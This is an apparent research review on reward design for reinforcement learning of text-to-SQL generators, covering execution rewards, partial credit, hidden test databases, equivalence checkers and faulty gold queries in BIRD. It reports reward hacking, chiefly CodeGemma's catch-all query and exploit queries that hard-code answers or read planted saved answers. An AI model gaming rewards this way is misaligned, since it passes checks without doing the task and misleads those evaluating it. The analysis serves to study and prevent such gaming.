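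Picture scores can also miss errors that a reader would see. *Chart2SVG* (2026) points out that a small shift in a chart's marks or ticks changes the data it conveys, even though the overall picture stays similar. An arrow pointing to the wrong box has the same effect in a diagram. In *VFIG*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced pixel scores with a vision-language model that rates whether each rendered diagram's elements are present, aligned, correctly connected and accurate in detail. On 100 diagrams, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89.

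That judge still scores only the rendered picture, so it would rate A, B and C the same. He, Liu and colleagues separately measure the share of the code's elements that are recognisable shapes, such as rectangles, circles and lines. This share rose during reinforcement learning even though the reward did not include it. The researchers had removed most code dominated by free-form paths from the earlier training data, so the model probably produced few drawings like B for the reward to reinforce.

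## Database queries: rewarding only the right result, or giving partial credit

In text-to-SQL, a generator receives a question in ordinary language and a database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, and writes an SQL query to answer the question. The main evaluation measure is execution accuracy. A program can also compute it during training, so developers can train on the same score they will report. They disagree about whether to reward anything else.

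Most of the research uses two benchmarks, Spider (2018) and BIRD (2023). Spider tests generators on databases they did not see in training. BIRD is harder. It has 12,751 questions, each with a gold query, on 95 large databases with messy contents, and it often includes a note clarifying an ambiguous term. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts score 92.96 percent on BIRD. BIRD's test set is not public, so most results below come from its 1,534 development questions, where one percentage point is about 15 questions.

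In 2017, Zhong and colleagues' Seq2SQL used a reward of +1 for a query that returned the right result, −1 for one that ran but returned something else, and −2 for one that did not run. On WikiSQL, a collection of about 80,000 simple questions about single tables, reinforcement learning raised execution accuracy from 57.1 to 59.4 percent. The network's design contributed far more, since the earlier model used for comparison scored 35.9 percent. Later in 2017, Xu, Liu and Song also found that reinforcement learning had limited benefit. Their system, SQLNet, predicted a query's conditions as a set, so their order did not matter, and it did better than Seq2SQL without using any reward.

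### Three ways to score a query

The approach returned in 2025 with much larger models that write out their reasoning before the query. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, kept the reward nearly as simple as Seq2SQL's:

R = 1 if the query returns the gold result

R = 0.1 if it runs but returns something else

R = 0 otherwise

*Reward Blindness* (2026) classifies this as an execution-only reward and leaves the 0.1 out of its formula. But the 0.1 is still partial credit, and GRPO can magnify it when no query in a group is correct.

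Yao and colleagues trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 28,000 questions from BIRD, Spider and a synthetic collection. They removed questions whose gold query returned nothing, because these can produce spurious rewards. The starting models came from OmniSQL, a family of models already trained on gold queries. Accuracy on BIRD's development questions rose from 63.9 to 68.9 percent for the smallest model, from 64.2 to 70.1 percent for the middle one and from 64.5 to 70.5 percent for the largest.

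Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, add several terms to the execution score:

R = 3·R_exec + 2·R_judge + R_syntax + R_schema + R_bigram + R_format

- R_exec is 1 if the result matches the gold result.
- R_judge is a language model's rating of the query against the gold query. The judge rates only queries that return the wrong result.
- R_syntax rewards a query that runs.
- R_schema compares the tables and columns in the two queries. It divides the number they share by the number that appear in either.
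- R_bigram does the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens.
- R_format rewards putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags.

Training used 8,026 BIRD questions, after two language models had helped remove faulty examples. On the development questions, the score rose from 45.2 to 58.7 percent for the model with 3 billion parameters, from 58.7 to 64.0 percent for the one with 7 billion, and from 63.1 to 65.3 percent for the one with 14 billion.

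A third design gives partial credit for the result and ignores the wording of the query. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues, 2025) averages three scores: the share of returned columns that are correct, the share of gold columns that are returned, and the ratio between the row counts of the returned and gold results.

The table applies all three designs to the shop's question about orders from 2023 above 100 dollars. The database includes the 300-dollar order from 2022. The Reasoning-SQL column assumes correct formatting and leaves out the judge's score, which could raise each wrong query's reward by up to 2 points if ratings run from 0 to 1. The last column leaves out Think2SQL's small format rewards.

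| Query | Right? | Arctic | Reasoning-SQL | Think2SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Yes | 1 | 7.00 | 1 |
| `order_date LIKE '2023%'` instead of `year = 2023` | Yes | 1 | 6.07 | 1 |
| `amount > 10` instead of `amount > 100` | No | 0.1 | 3.83 | 0.89 |
| Year missing | No | 0.1 | 3.25 | 0.89 |

Pourreza and colleagues write that they chose the weights so that no wrong query can score higher than a right one, but this also depends on the judge being strict. A wrong query could score almost 6 if it closely resembled the gold query and the judge mistakenly rated it highly, while a right query worded very differently might score little more than 5.

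### Why partial credit might help, and how it can mislead

The main argument for partial credit is that when the reward depends only on the execution result, the model learns nothing from a group with no right query. Under Reasoning-SQL's reward, the query with the wrong amount can still score higher than the one that ignores the year. Developers can also make such groups less common by sampling more queries per question. At a success rate of 5 percent, 66 percent of groups of eight contain no right query, compared with 44 percent of groups of 16, the size that Yao and colleagues used.

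A graded score is most useful at the start of training. Stoisser, Martell and Fauqueur (2025) found in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* that text similarity was the best single reward because it varies continuously, but that relying on it alone could hurt later in training. Their evidence is weak because they had a language model judge the queries instead of running them.

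Text similarity also affects training when every query in a group is right. An execution reward gives such queries the same score, but Reasoning-SQL gives the gold wording 7 points and the `order_date` version 6.07, so GRPO makes the `order_date` version less likely. This brings back some of the pressure to copy the gold query that execution rewards were supposed to remove.

The main argument against partial credit is that a generator can raise its score on the extra reward terms without answering more questions correctly. In Pourreza and colleagues' tests, adding the bigram term raised bigram similarity by 3.9 points but execution accuracy by only 0.65 points, or ten questions. Yao and colleagues report that finer-grained rewards made their models "lazy", meaning that the models settled for easy short-term rewards instead of correct answers, but they give no measurements of this.

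### When returning everything paid

Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, describe a clear case. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, SQLCoder and CodeGemma, on questions about athletes and their medals. A query that failed to run received −100. A query that ran received the sum of three amounts:

- 1 point for running
- up to 100 points for overlap with the right answer
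- 1,000 points for exactly the right answer

One question asked for the city where Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals, which was Kuala Lumpur. During training, CodeGemma wrote a query of this form:

```
SELECT * FROM medal m JOIN … WHERE a.name = 'Shevon Jemie Lai'
```

The query selects every column for every medal the athlete won, including cities, tournaments and formats. Kuala Lumpur is somewhere in the result, so the query earned 1 + 100 = 101 points. CodeGemma could earn the same reward on other questions by changing only the name, and training kept reinforcing this pattern.

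An exact answer would have earned 1,101 points, but the bonus didn't prevent this because Kulkarni and Srikumar sampled only two queries per question. With two samples, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it leads by one point or by a thousand. The catch-all query therefore received the same advantage whenever the other query failed or returned less of the answer. The bonus made a difference only if one of the two was exactly right.

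Penalizing unwanted output would reduce the problem. Think2SQL's measure would lower the catch-all query's score for its extra columns and rows, but the query would still earn at least a third of the maximum because its result includes every column of the right answer.

SQLCoder did not learn the trick from the same reward. Its exact-match score (here, the share of questions with exactly the right answer) rose from 31.5 to 49.8 percent. CodeGemma learned to write more queries that run, but hardly any more that were right. The share of its queries that failed to run fell from 11.1 to 4.5 percent, while its exact-match score rose from 49.48 to 49.65 percent, a gain of one question out of 578.

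Kulkarni and Srikumar do not report how often the catch-all query appeared. It was probably rare in the version of CodeGemma they tested, which they had selected for its performance on separate questions. That version's partial-credit score was 50.4 percent, less than a point above its exact-match score, and frequent use of the query should have made the gap much larger. The example shows only that training can reinforce such a query.

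### Rewarding progress between attempts

*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for improving a query. During training, the generator has up to four attempts at each question. After a wrong attempt, a program compares the query with the gold query clause by clause and reports, for example, that a grouping is missing. At test time the generator has one attempt and receives no feedback.

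The reward for a series of attempts has four parts:

- 0.5 for the right format
- 0.5 if the first and last queries both run, 0.25 if only the last one runs, and −0.25 if only the first one does
- 2 × 0.5^(k−1) if attempt k is the first to return the right result
- Δ if Δ is positive, and −0.25 otherwise

Δ is the last query's similarity to the gold query minus the first query's similarity to it. Similarity is the average of a clause-by-clause comparison score and the bigram score from Reasoning-SQL.

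Potential-based shaping also rewards differences, but its starting value is fixed before the generator acts. Here the generator writes the first query itself, so a worse start can lead to a larger Δ. Halving the reward for each extra attempt is meant to counter this. By the formulas, if the format is right and all the queries run, a generator that succeeds immediately earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 − 0.25 = 2.75, where the 0.25 is the penalty for making no improvement. If it succeeds on the second attempt and Δ is positive, it earns 2 + Δ. Succeeding on the second attempt therefore earns more only if Δ exceeds 0.75, which requires a very poor first query.

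If late success received the full 2 points, the second route would score 3 + Δ, always more than getting the answer right immediately. Zhang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model without the halving. Its reward kept rising during training, but its accuracy on BIRD fell from 52.3 percent before training to 47.5 percent. With the halving, accuracy reached 64.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that without it, the model relied on feedback to repair its queries and got worse at writing the first one, which is the only one that counts at test time.

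Partial credit seems to have helped within this design. Accuracy was 61.6 percent without the clause comparison in the reward and 62.1 percent without the bigram score. Ordinary training with one attempt reached 61.2 percent, but it also lacked the feedback between attempts, so the 3.1-point difference from the full version doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. All these figures use a majority vote among eight queries. With a single query, the full version scored 62.6 percent.

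### Comparing like with like

Comparing scores across papers is a poor way to judge which reward is better. Four of these studies tested the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on BIRD's development questions. Papicchio and colleagues measured 47.6 percent, Yao and colleagues 50.9, Zhang and colleagues 52.3, and Pourreza and colleagues 58.7. The studies use different prompts and sampling settings, and Pourreza and colleagues first have another model pick out the relevant parts of the schema. The resulting spread of 11 points is larger than any measured effect of partial credit.

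To compare their reward fairly with Reasoning-SQL's, Yao and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on BIRD alone. They report a lead of 2.28 points on BIRD and 5.77 on Spider. However, the BIRD score they use for Reasoning-SQL, 64.21, belongs to an untrained model that Pourreza and colleagues prompted with examples of the learned reasoning. The trained model scored 65.31, which reduces the lead to 1.18 points. The starting scores also differ. Spider-DK, in the last row, is a version of Spider that requires more background knowledge.

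| Benchmark | Reasoning-SQL, before and after training | Arctic, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 63.1 → 65.3 | 61.5 → 66.5 |
| Spider | 79.4 → 81.4 | 86.6 → 87.2 |
| Spider-DK | 71.4 → 73.0 | 73.6 → 75.1 |

Arctic, which used the simpler reward, gained more than Reasoning-SQL on BIRD, less on Spider, and about the same on Spider-DK. The studies also filtered their training data differently, so this comparison can't show that the simpler reward is better.

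Two studies changed the reward and kept the rest of their own set-up the same. These are their results on BIRD's development questions.

| Model | Execution reward | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, Pourreza and colleagues | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| 3 billion parameters, Papicchio and colleagues | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| The same 3-billion model, trained on worked examples first | 48.2 | 48.2 |

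Partial credit gained 1.7 points, or 26 questions, in the first comparison and 1.5 points in the second. These differences are small for a test of this size. If two equally good models disagreed on a tenth of the questions, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.8 points between them. The gain disappeared when the 3-billion-parameter model had first learned from worked examples. This fits the argument about rare successes, because a generator that already writes more correct queries needs partial credit less. But one pair of runs is weak evidence.

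*SQL-ASTRA* (2026) reports a larger gain on BIRD, 5 percent over GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1. Its generator makes several attempts, and the method also changes how it combines their scores, so partial credit may account for only part of the gain. Yao and colleagues, however, write that none of the alternative rewards they tried brought a significant improvement, but they publish no figures for them. The controlled results therefore slightly favour partial credit for small models that start out weak, but give little reason to expect a benefit for a model that already does well.

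Other choices can matter more than whether to give partial credit. In Yao and colleagues' tests with 32-billion-parameter models, a better prompt raised accuracy on BIRD from 67.9 to 70.5 percent. For a 14-billion-parameter model, adding unfiltered synthetic questions lowered accuracy from 64.9 to 64.6 percent, while adding only those that an earlier model could sometimes solve raised it to 66.5 percent.

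Strong systems have used both kinds of reward. Wang and colleagues adopted Arctic's rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 for one of the generators in a larger system, which reached 81.67 percent on BIRD's test set and led the public ranking in November 2025. That system also generates many candidate queries and uses a second trained model to choose among them. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* describes a single model that has since passed the human mark of 92.96 percent. Its developers shaped the reward to target two common failures and trained on data from which experts had removed wrong gold answers.

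## Wrong database queries that return the right result

*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) describes a language model that had to count the distinct customers who bought a grocery product in 2025. Its query counted distinct orders instead. In the database the model could explore, ten customers had bought groceries and each had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. In a changed copy of the database, 12 customers had bought groceries, and two of them had placed five orders between them. The query returns 15 there instead of 12.

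The shop's query without the year earns false positive reward in the same way, and training can make such queries more likely.

### Programs that are right by accident

The problem predates large language models. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied systems that learn to turn questions about tables into small programs when the training data contain only the answers. They call a program spurious if it returns the right answer for the wrong reason. One of their example questions is where the last 1st place finish in a table occurred.

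| Venue | Year | Event | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2001 | 400m | 2nd | 47.12 |
| Finland | 2003 | 400m | 1st | 46.69 |
| Germany | 2005 | 400m | 11th | 46.62 |
| Thailand | 2007 | relay | 1st | 182.05 |
| China | 2008 | relay | 7th | 180.32 |

A correct program takes the rows with a first place, picks the last one and returns its venue, Thailand. One spurious program picks the first-place row with the longest time, which also has Thailand as its venue. Another subtracts 1 from the year in the table's last row and returns the venue for 2007, which is also Thailand.

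Wrong programs that return the right answer are very common. Pasupat and Liang found about 25,000 programs per question that returned the right answer. On questions for which they had written a correct program, only about 3,000 on average still gave the same answers as that program when the table changed.

To remove the others, they shuffled and resampled the contents of each table to make 30 altered versions. In one version, the correct program returns China and the longest-time program returns Germany. They chose the five versions that best separated the programs and paid crowd workers to answer the question again for each. The workers' answers ruled out every program for 11.3 percent of the questions, and they ruled out the correct ones for 9 percent. For the remaining questions, they ruled out 92.1 percent of the spurious programs.

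If a dataset has gold queries, nobody needs to answer the questions again, because the gold query can supply the answer for any altered database. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used this to build a stricter evaluation measure called test-suite accuracy. A query passes if it returns the gold result on every database in a suite, which they assemble in three steps:

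1. Change one thing at a time in the gold query, such as a number, a comparison or a column name, or drop a part of it. This gives an average of 94 "neighbour" queries, most of them wrong.
2. Generate databases with random contents that fit the schema, and add the values in the gold query and close variants of them.
3. Keep a database only if it separates the gold query from a neighbour that no database in the suite has separated yet.

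In the shop example, one neighbour is the query without the year condition. The test suite can catch it only if one of its databases includes a large order from another year.

Zhong and colleagues tested 21 systems on Spider. Accuracy on the benchmark's own databases was 6.5 points higher on average than test-suite accuracy, and 11 points higher on the hardest questions. A gap remained when Rai and colleagues later regraded the queries of eight published Spider systems. Between 8.1 and 14.9 percent of the queries that passed on the original database failed on at least one database in the test suite, although ties and ambiguous gold queries account for some of these failures.

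Random databases can also cause a correct query to fail. The shop's `year` column should always agree with `order_date`, but a random database may contain an order dated 2022 with 2023 in the `year` column. A correct query that filters on `order_date` would then return a different result from the gold query. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this risk with a table of basketball results in which the winner has the lower score. They also warn that their suites cover every part of the gold query but not of the generated one, so someone could write a wrong query that passes because it differs from the gold query only in extreme cases. They had never seen a model produce such a query, but they recommended checking again once researchers began to optimise for the measure.

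### Paying only for agreement on hidden databases

Rai and colleagues moved the extra databases into the reward. The model can explore the original database D₀, while its final query also runs on hidden copies D₁ to D_K. Let Cₖ be 1 if the query returns the gold result on database Dₖ and 0 otherwise. The usual reward is C₀. They propose two replacements:

R_strict = C₀ × C₁ × … × C_K

R_mean = C₀ × (C₁ + … + C_K) / K

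If a query passes on the original database and on one of two copies, the strict reward is 0 and the mean reward is 0.5. If it fails on the original database, both rewards are 0.

Each copy changes the part of the database the question is about. Some changes keep the right answer the same but expose a particular mistake. For example, adding an order from an existing customer doesn't change the number of customers but raises the number of orders, which shows that the grocery query is wrong. Other changes, such as adding new customers, alter the right answer. These catch a model that looks up the answer while exploring and then submits `SELECT 10`.

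Before training, Rai and colleagues scored prepared queries for 1,302 questions about synthetic retail data. The queries were 1,814 with realistic bugs, 2,839 deliberate exploits and 2,847 correct ones.

| Scoring method | Buggy queries paid in full | Exploits paid in full | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original database, duplicate rows ignored | 37.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Original database, duplicate rows counted | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
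| Strict reward, copies chosen at random | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Strict reward, copies chosen to catch these bugs | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first two rows differ only in how they compare results. Common implementations of execution accuracy treat a result as a set, so repeated rows disappear. That comparison rewarded all 203 queries that left out a necessary `DISTINCT`, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates. *DualSQL* (2026) addresses this fault without adding databases. Its reward uses a stricter comparison that counts duplicates and checks row order but ignores column order.

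The fall in rewarded exploits from 54.1 to 1.9 percent depends on the mix of exploits the researchers wrote. These were 1,302 queries that stated the answer outright, 1,302 that returned nothing, and 235 that selected the right rows by their identification numbers. The ordinary reward accepted all 1,537 queries of the first and third kinds, or 54.1 percent of the total. It accepted none of the queries that returned nothing, because the question set excluded questions with empty answers. Hidden copies clearly block a model from earning the reward by copying out an answer it has seen, since none of the queries that stated the answer worked on them. But 54 of the queries with identification numbers still worked, because the copies kept the same numbers.

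Testing on altered copies of the database is less effective against ordinary bugs. A copy catches a bug only if it changes the rows that the bug affects, and more than a third of the queries that failed to account for refunds still earned full reward. A single larger visible database caught more of the ordinary bugs. With 150 customers, as many as in the original and two copies combined, it passed only 7.8 percent of buggy queries, but it also passed every query that stated the answer or listed identification numbers.

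No correct query was rejected, which is encouraging, but the way Rai and colleagues selected questions made this likely. They kept a question only if its gold query agreed with a separately written program on every database and with all its paraphrases. Their copies also follow the retailer's business rules, which avoids contradictions like the mismatched year and date.

### What training with hidden databases changed

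Rai and colleagues then trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either the ordinary reward or the mean form of the new one. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the questions and other random parts of training. The test had 331 questions of kinds not used in training, and a query counted as correct only if it passed on the original database and four further copies. The last column gives the difference in test-suite accuracy on Spider.

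| Seed | Ordinary reward | Hidden databases | Difference in points | Difference on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 | +1.6 |

Hidden databases seem to have hurt performance on the retail questions and helped on Spider, but seed 1 reverses both results. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the retail questions runs from −4.7 to −1.8 points, but it only covers how the difference might change if the same six trained models answered other questions. Someone choosing a reward needs to know what would happen in a new training run, and the three differences in the table span 8.4 points. Treating the runs as the random sample gives an interval from −13.7 to +7.3 points for the retail questions and from −3.2 to +6.4 for Spider, so either reward could be better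 on either test.

The gain on Spider also comes mostly from a decline under the ordinary reward, not an improvement under the reward that uses hidden databases. The model scored 29.1 percent before this training, 27.8 percent after training with the ordinary reward, and 29.3 percent after training with hidden databases.

A large difference was unlikely because the two rewards were nearly always the same. Between 84 and 88 percent of the queries sampled in training passed on the original database, and only 5 to 8 percent of those failed on a copy. The rewards therefore disagreed on about 5 to 7 percent of samples. GRPO could use few of these disagreements, since it gets no training signal from a group whose samples all earn the same reward. In one run, 28 of 240 groups had unequal rewards with the hidden databases, and 26 would have had unequal rewards without them. Nearly nine in ten groups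 provided no training signal under either reward, which may also be why chance had so much influence on the results.

Rai and colleagues read 48 wrong attempts by the trained models and found only genuine mistakes, such as using an order's date instead of its payment date. None used the exploits that the new reward was best at blocking. In a separate test, they planted a table of saved answers in the database and taught the model to read it sometimes. Training with the ordinary reward reduced this from 16.9 to 2.1 percent of test samples, and training with the strict reward reduced it to 1.5 percent. Even under the ordinary reward, attempts that read the saved answers earned less on average than other attempts (0.65 compared with 0.88).

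On a harder set of 36 questions, where hidden databases might matter more, 89 percent of the starting model's passes were lucky. During training with the ordinary reward, the share of samples that passed on the original database but failed on a copy rose from 58.8 to 72.9 percent. With the strict reward, it hardly changed, going from 52.9 to 53.3 percent. This is evidence that a reward from one database can reinforce wrong queries when the model writes few correct ones. But the model didn't learn to write correct queries with the strict reward either. Test accuracy was 6.3 percent with the strict reward and 7.1 percent with the ordinary one, both below the starting model's 9.4 percent. There was only one training run with each reward.

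### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Testing on a few altered databases can easily miss a mistake in a query. An equivalence checker searches directly for a database that would expose it. *VeriEQL* (2024) translates two queries into a logical formula that can be true only if their results differ on some database of limited size. A solver then either finds such a database, which refutes equivalence, or shows that none exists within the limit. A database with a single 300-dollar order from 2022 is enough to show that the shop's gold query and the query without the year are not equivalent.

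Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, used this checker in ReViSQL, a method that trains on gold queries corrected by experts. They first trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, with an ordinary execution reward and ran the checker on every query that earned the reward. Over 300 training steps, the checker refuted an average of 32.8 percent of these queries. The share ranged from 28.8 to 38.4 percent and didn't fall as the model improved. In a typical case, the gold query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the generated query averaged the prices of individual items. The two averages were equal because the customer had only ever ordered one item at a time.

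Their revised reward takes the checker's verdict into account:

- 0 if the query's result differs from the gold result
- 0.8 if the results match but the checker refutes equivalence
- 1 if the results match and the checker confirms equivalence, runs out of time or cannot handle the query

Zhu and colleagues chose a small reduction in reward. The better reason for this caution is that the counterexample may be a database that could never exist. Their stated reason is that the checker sometimes times out or meets an unsupported feature, but their formula already gives a reward of 1 in those cases.

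The effect of the reduction depends on the other queries in the group. Suppose all 16 queries in a group return the right result and the checker refutes four of them. Under the GRPO formula that Zhu and colleagues give, each refuted query has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had earned 0. A query refuted by mistake gets this full penalty too, even though the reduction is small. Now suppose eight queries fail, four earn 1, and four are refuted and earn 0.8. Each refuted query then has an advantage of +0.77, compared with +1.21 for the queries that earned 1, so training still reinforces it.

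Refutations can be misleading, because the gold query may be wrong or the question ambiguous. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) extended VeriEQL to handle dates and text better and applied it to ten systems' queries for BIRD. For one system, which had an execution accuracy of 71.3 percent, the checker and counterexamples found for the other systems together refuted 207 passing queries, about 19 percent of the total that passed. The researchers examined 50 of the refuted queries by hand and judged 26 percent to be wrong. In another 10 percent the question was ambiguous, and in most cases the gold query was at fault. If the same proportions hold for all 207, about 5 percent of the system's passing queries were wrong.

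Faulty gold queries should explain fewer of the refutations in ReViSQL, because experts had corrected its data, but impossible databases remain a concern. ReViSQL's checker reduces every column to a whole number or text, and those types don't stop the solver from giving an order dated 2022 a `year` of 2023. *SpotIt+* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by extracting constraints from the database to make the counterexamples realistic.

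The checker can also miss real differences because ReViSQL limits it to two rows per table. For example, a query that lists customers with more than five orders and one that lists customers with more than six both return nothing on a database with only two orders, so the checker would find no difference.

### Three percentages and an untested reward term

Two of the studies' three figures for wrong queries that pass look similar. Rai and colleagues report that 29.5 percent of their prepared buggy queries passed on one database, and Zhu and colleagues report that the checker refuted 32.8 percent of passing queries. The first is a share of wrong queries and the second is a share of passing queries, so their closeness is a coincidence. To see how the two shares can differ, suppose 29.5 percent of all wrong queries pass. If a model writes 900 right queries and 100 wrong ones, about 30 wrong queries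 pass, which is 3 percent of passing queries. If it writes 400 right and 600 wrong, 177 wrong queries pass, which is 31 percent of passing queries.

In training, 5 to 8 percent of passing queries failed on a hidden copy. This figure has the same denominator as the 32.8 percent, but the two measure different things. Two or three altered copies miss many bugs, so the lower figure probably understates the number of wrong queries. The checker searches all databases up to its limit, including some that could not occur, so the higher figure may count some right queries as wrong. The models, questions and methods of comparing results also differed. Neither figure reliably estimates how often execution rewards reward wrong queries in general.

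It is also unclear how much the checker helped ReViSQL, because the revised reward also includes what Zhu and colleagues call process rewards. The model must write down what each of BIRD's explanatory notes requires and later confirm that its query complies. It loses 0.1 for each of these two steps it omits. A program only searches for the required text, so a model could avoid the penalty without using the notes properly.

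With both parts of the reward, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with the execution reward on one corrected version of BIRD's test questions and 3.8 points higher on another. That comparison changes the checker term, the process penalties and the prompt together, and no experiment in the paper adds the checker term alone, so its contribution is unknown. A smaller test suggests that the process penalties account for much of the gain. After they were added, the number of failed validation questions fell from 33 to 23, and failures caused by ignoring a note fell from eight to one.

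### Equal average rewards do not guarantee blindness

*Reward Blindness* approaches the subject through theory. For a reward R and a type of error e, it defines reward error sensitivity as

RES(R, e) = | E[R | e present] − E[R | e absent] |

An error's sensitivity is the difference between the average reward of queries with the error and that of queries without it. According to the paper's theorem, if the sensitivity is zero, nothing in training systematically makes the error more or less common.

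The proof first splits the policy gradient into a part for queries with the error and a part for queries without it. If both kinds earn the same average reward and the baseline equals that average, the average advantage is zero in each part. This step is correct, but the gradient multiplies each query's advantage by the direction that makes that query more likely, and the average of these products can be nonzero even when the average advantage is zero. The proof includes the caveat that the error's frequency can still change if the error is correlated with other features that affect the reward.

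Such correlations can be strong enough to defeat the conclusion. Suppose the error is an unnecessary join, which connects a table that the query doesn't need. A generator writes ten queries for each of seven questions:

| Questions | Queries with the extra join | Queries without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions | 6, all right | 24, all wrong |
| Four questions | 4, all wrong | 36, all right |
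| Total | 10, of which 6 right | 60, of which 36 right |

With a reward of 1 for a right result and 0 otherwise, both columns average 0.6 and the sensitivity is zero. Training makes right queries more likely for each question, so the extra join becomes more common on the first three questions and rarer on the other four. If training succeeds completely, 30 of 70 queries will contain the join, up from 10. In a simple policy with one parameter per question, this increase begins with the first update, because probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 shift more easily than 0.9 and 0.1.

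Equal average reward is therefore not enough. The conclusion holds if the error never affects the reward and the parameters that control the error don't influence anything else that affects the reward. Language models don't meet the second condition, because the same parameters produce every part of a query.

The definition also discards the direction of the difference. If a wrong query always passes on the training database while the generator's other queries often fail, the error has high sensitivity. *Reward Blindness* gives an approximate formula in which errors with higher sensitivity disappear faster, but training would make this error more common.

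The paper's simulation supports the theorem only under favourable conditions. In place of a language model, its policy has two separate probabilities, one for an error in a filter condition and one for an error in a join, so the two kinds of error are independent by design. When join errors never changed the result, their rate was still 20 percent after 2,000 steps with an execution reward, while filter errors fell from 30 to 0.4 percent. When 30 percent of join errors did change the result, their rate fell to 5.4 percent by step 500. A reward that also penalised detected errors lowered it to 2.1 percent. These results confirm that an execution reward puts no direct pressure on an error it cannot detect, but the simulation doesn't test correlated errors like those in the seven questions above.

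### Wrong queries and wasteful ones

*Reward Blindness* groups together all errors that leave the result unchanged, but some of these make a query wrong and others only make it slow. Its list includes a query that uses the wrong column, which happens to contain the right value. This query will fail when the data change. The list also includes a query that has an unnecessary subquery but is equivalent to a simpler one, so it will return the right result on any database.

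In the paper's opening example, someone asks how many female students are enrolled. The gold query reads only the student table, while the generated query also joins the enrollment and course tables. The paper calls the extra join redundant because the two counts are equal. But if a student enrolls in a second course, an ordinary count after the join will include her twice. Unless the query counts distinct students or the database allows only one enrollment per student, the join is a mistake, even though the query returns the right count on the current data.

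Zhong and colleagues give an example of a harmless join. A query counts cars with more than 150 horsepower and also joins a table of car names. Each car matches one name, so the count is always right, and the join only adds running time.

The two queries need different remedies. Hidden databases, test suites and equivalence checkers can show that the student query is wrong, because it returns a different result on some possible database. They can't detect a problem with the car query, so the reward needs a separate term for efficiency to discourage it.

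*Reward Blindness* proposes a reward term that divides the smallest number of joins that could answer the question by the number the query uses. As with other partial credit, if this term also applies to queries with the wrong result, a group with no right answers will train the model to write simpler wrong queries. Applying it only when the result is right would avoid this and teach the model to prefer the one with fewer joins when two queries both return the right result.

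## Training on gold queries that contain errors

Hidden databases and equivalence checkers test whether a generated query agrees with the gold query, which helps only if the gold query is right. In BIRD it often isn't. One training question asks how many of the users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male. Zhu and colleagues, who developed ReViSQL, corrected its gold query. In shortened form, the two versions are:

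```
Original:   SELECT COUNT(TweetID) … WHERE Likes > 10 AND Gender = 'Male'
Corrected:  SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT UserID) … WHERE Likes > 1000 AND Gender = 'Male'
```

The original query sets the threshold at 10 likes and counts tweets instead of users. Suppose one man posted two tweets, with 1,500 and 2,000 likes, and another man posted one with 40 likes. The right answer is 1, but the query returns 3.

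| Generated query | Result | Reward with original gold | Reward with corrected gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right threshold, counts tweets | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both mistakes | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Computing the execution reward against the original gold query penalizes the correct query and rewards the wrong one. Testing on more databases wouldn't help, because a query with the same two mistakes as the gold query returns the same results on all of them.

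Thinking Machines writes that mislabelled items reverse the training signal. This happens only if the generator sometimes makes the same mistake as the annotator. Few generators would write 10 for "over 1000", so every sampled query for this question would probably earn 0, and the group would contribute nothing to training. Leaving out `DISTINCT` is a more likely mistake. If that were the gold query's only fault and two of eight sampled queries shared it, GRPO would give those two an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct queries an advantage of −0.58.

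### How common the errors are

Zhu and colleagues randomly sampled about 2,500 items from BIRD's training set. For each item, an expert worked through a checklist, then read a language model's report on the item and proposed corrections. A second expert checked the proposal, and others settled disagreements. The second experts rejected 16.2 percent of the initial proposals.

| Fault | Share of items |
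|---|---|
| Wrong gold query | 52.1% |
| Flawed question | 26.2% |
| Wrong supplied knowledge | 18.2% |
| Question the database cannot answer | 1.5% |
| At least one of these | 61.1% |

The language model was correct in 90.6 percent of the errors it reported but found only 24.5 percent of all the errors, so an automatic check would have missed most of them.

Many of the faults are subtler than a wrong threshold. One gold query returns only one film, although the question asks for the films with the most ratings and several could tie. Another computes the range of basketball players' body mass index without excluding players whose measurements are missing. If a corrected query returned the same result as the original, the item went back for review, so the query corrections affect which outputs earn the reward. The experts also rewrote questions whose gold result was empty. The corrected dataset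 is called BIRD-Platinum.

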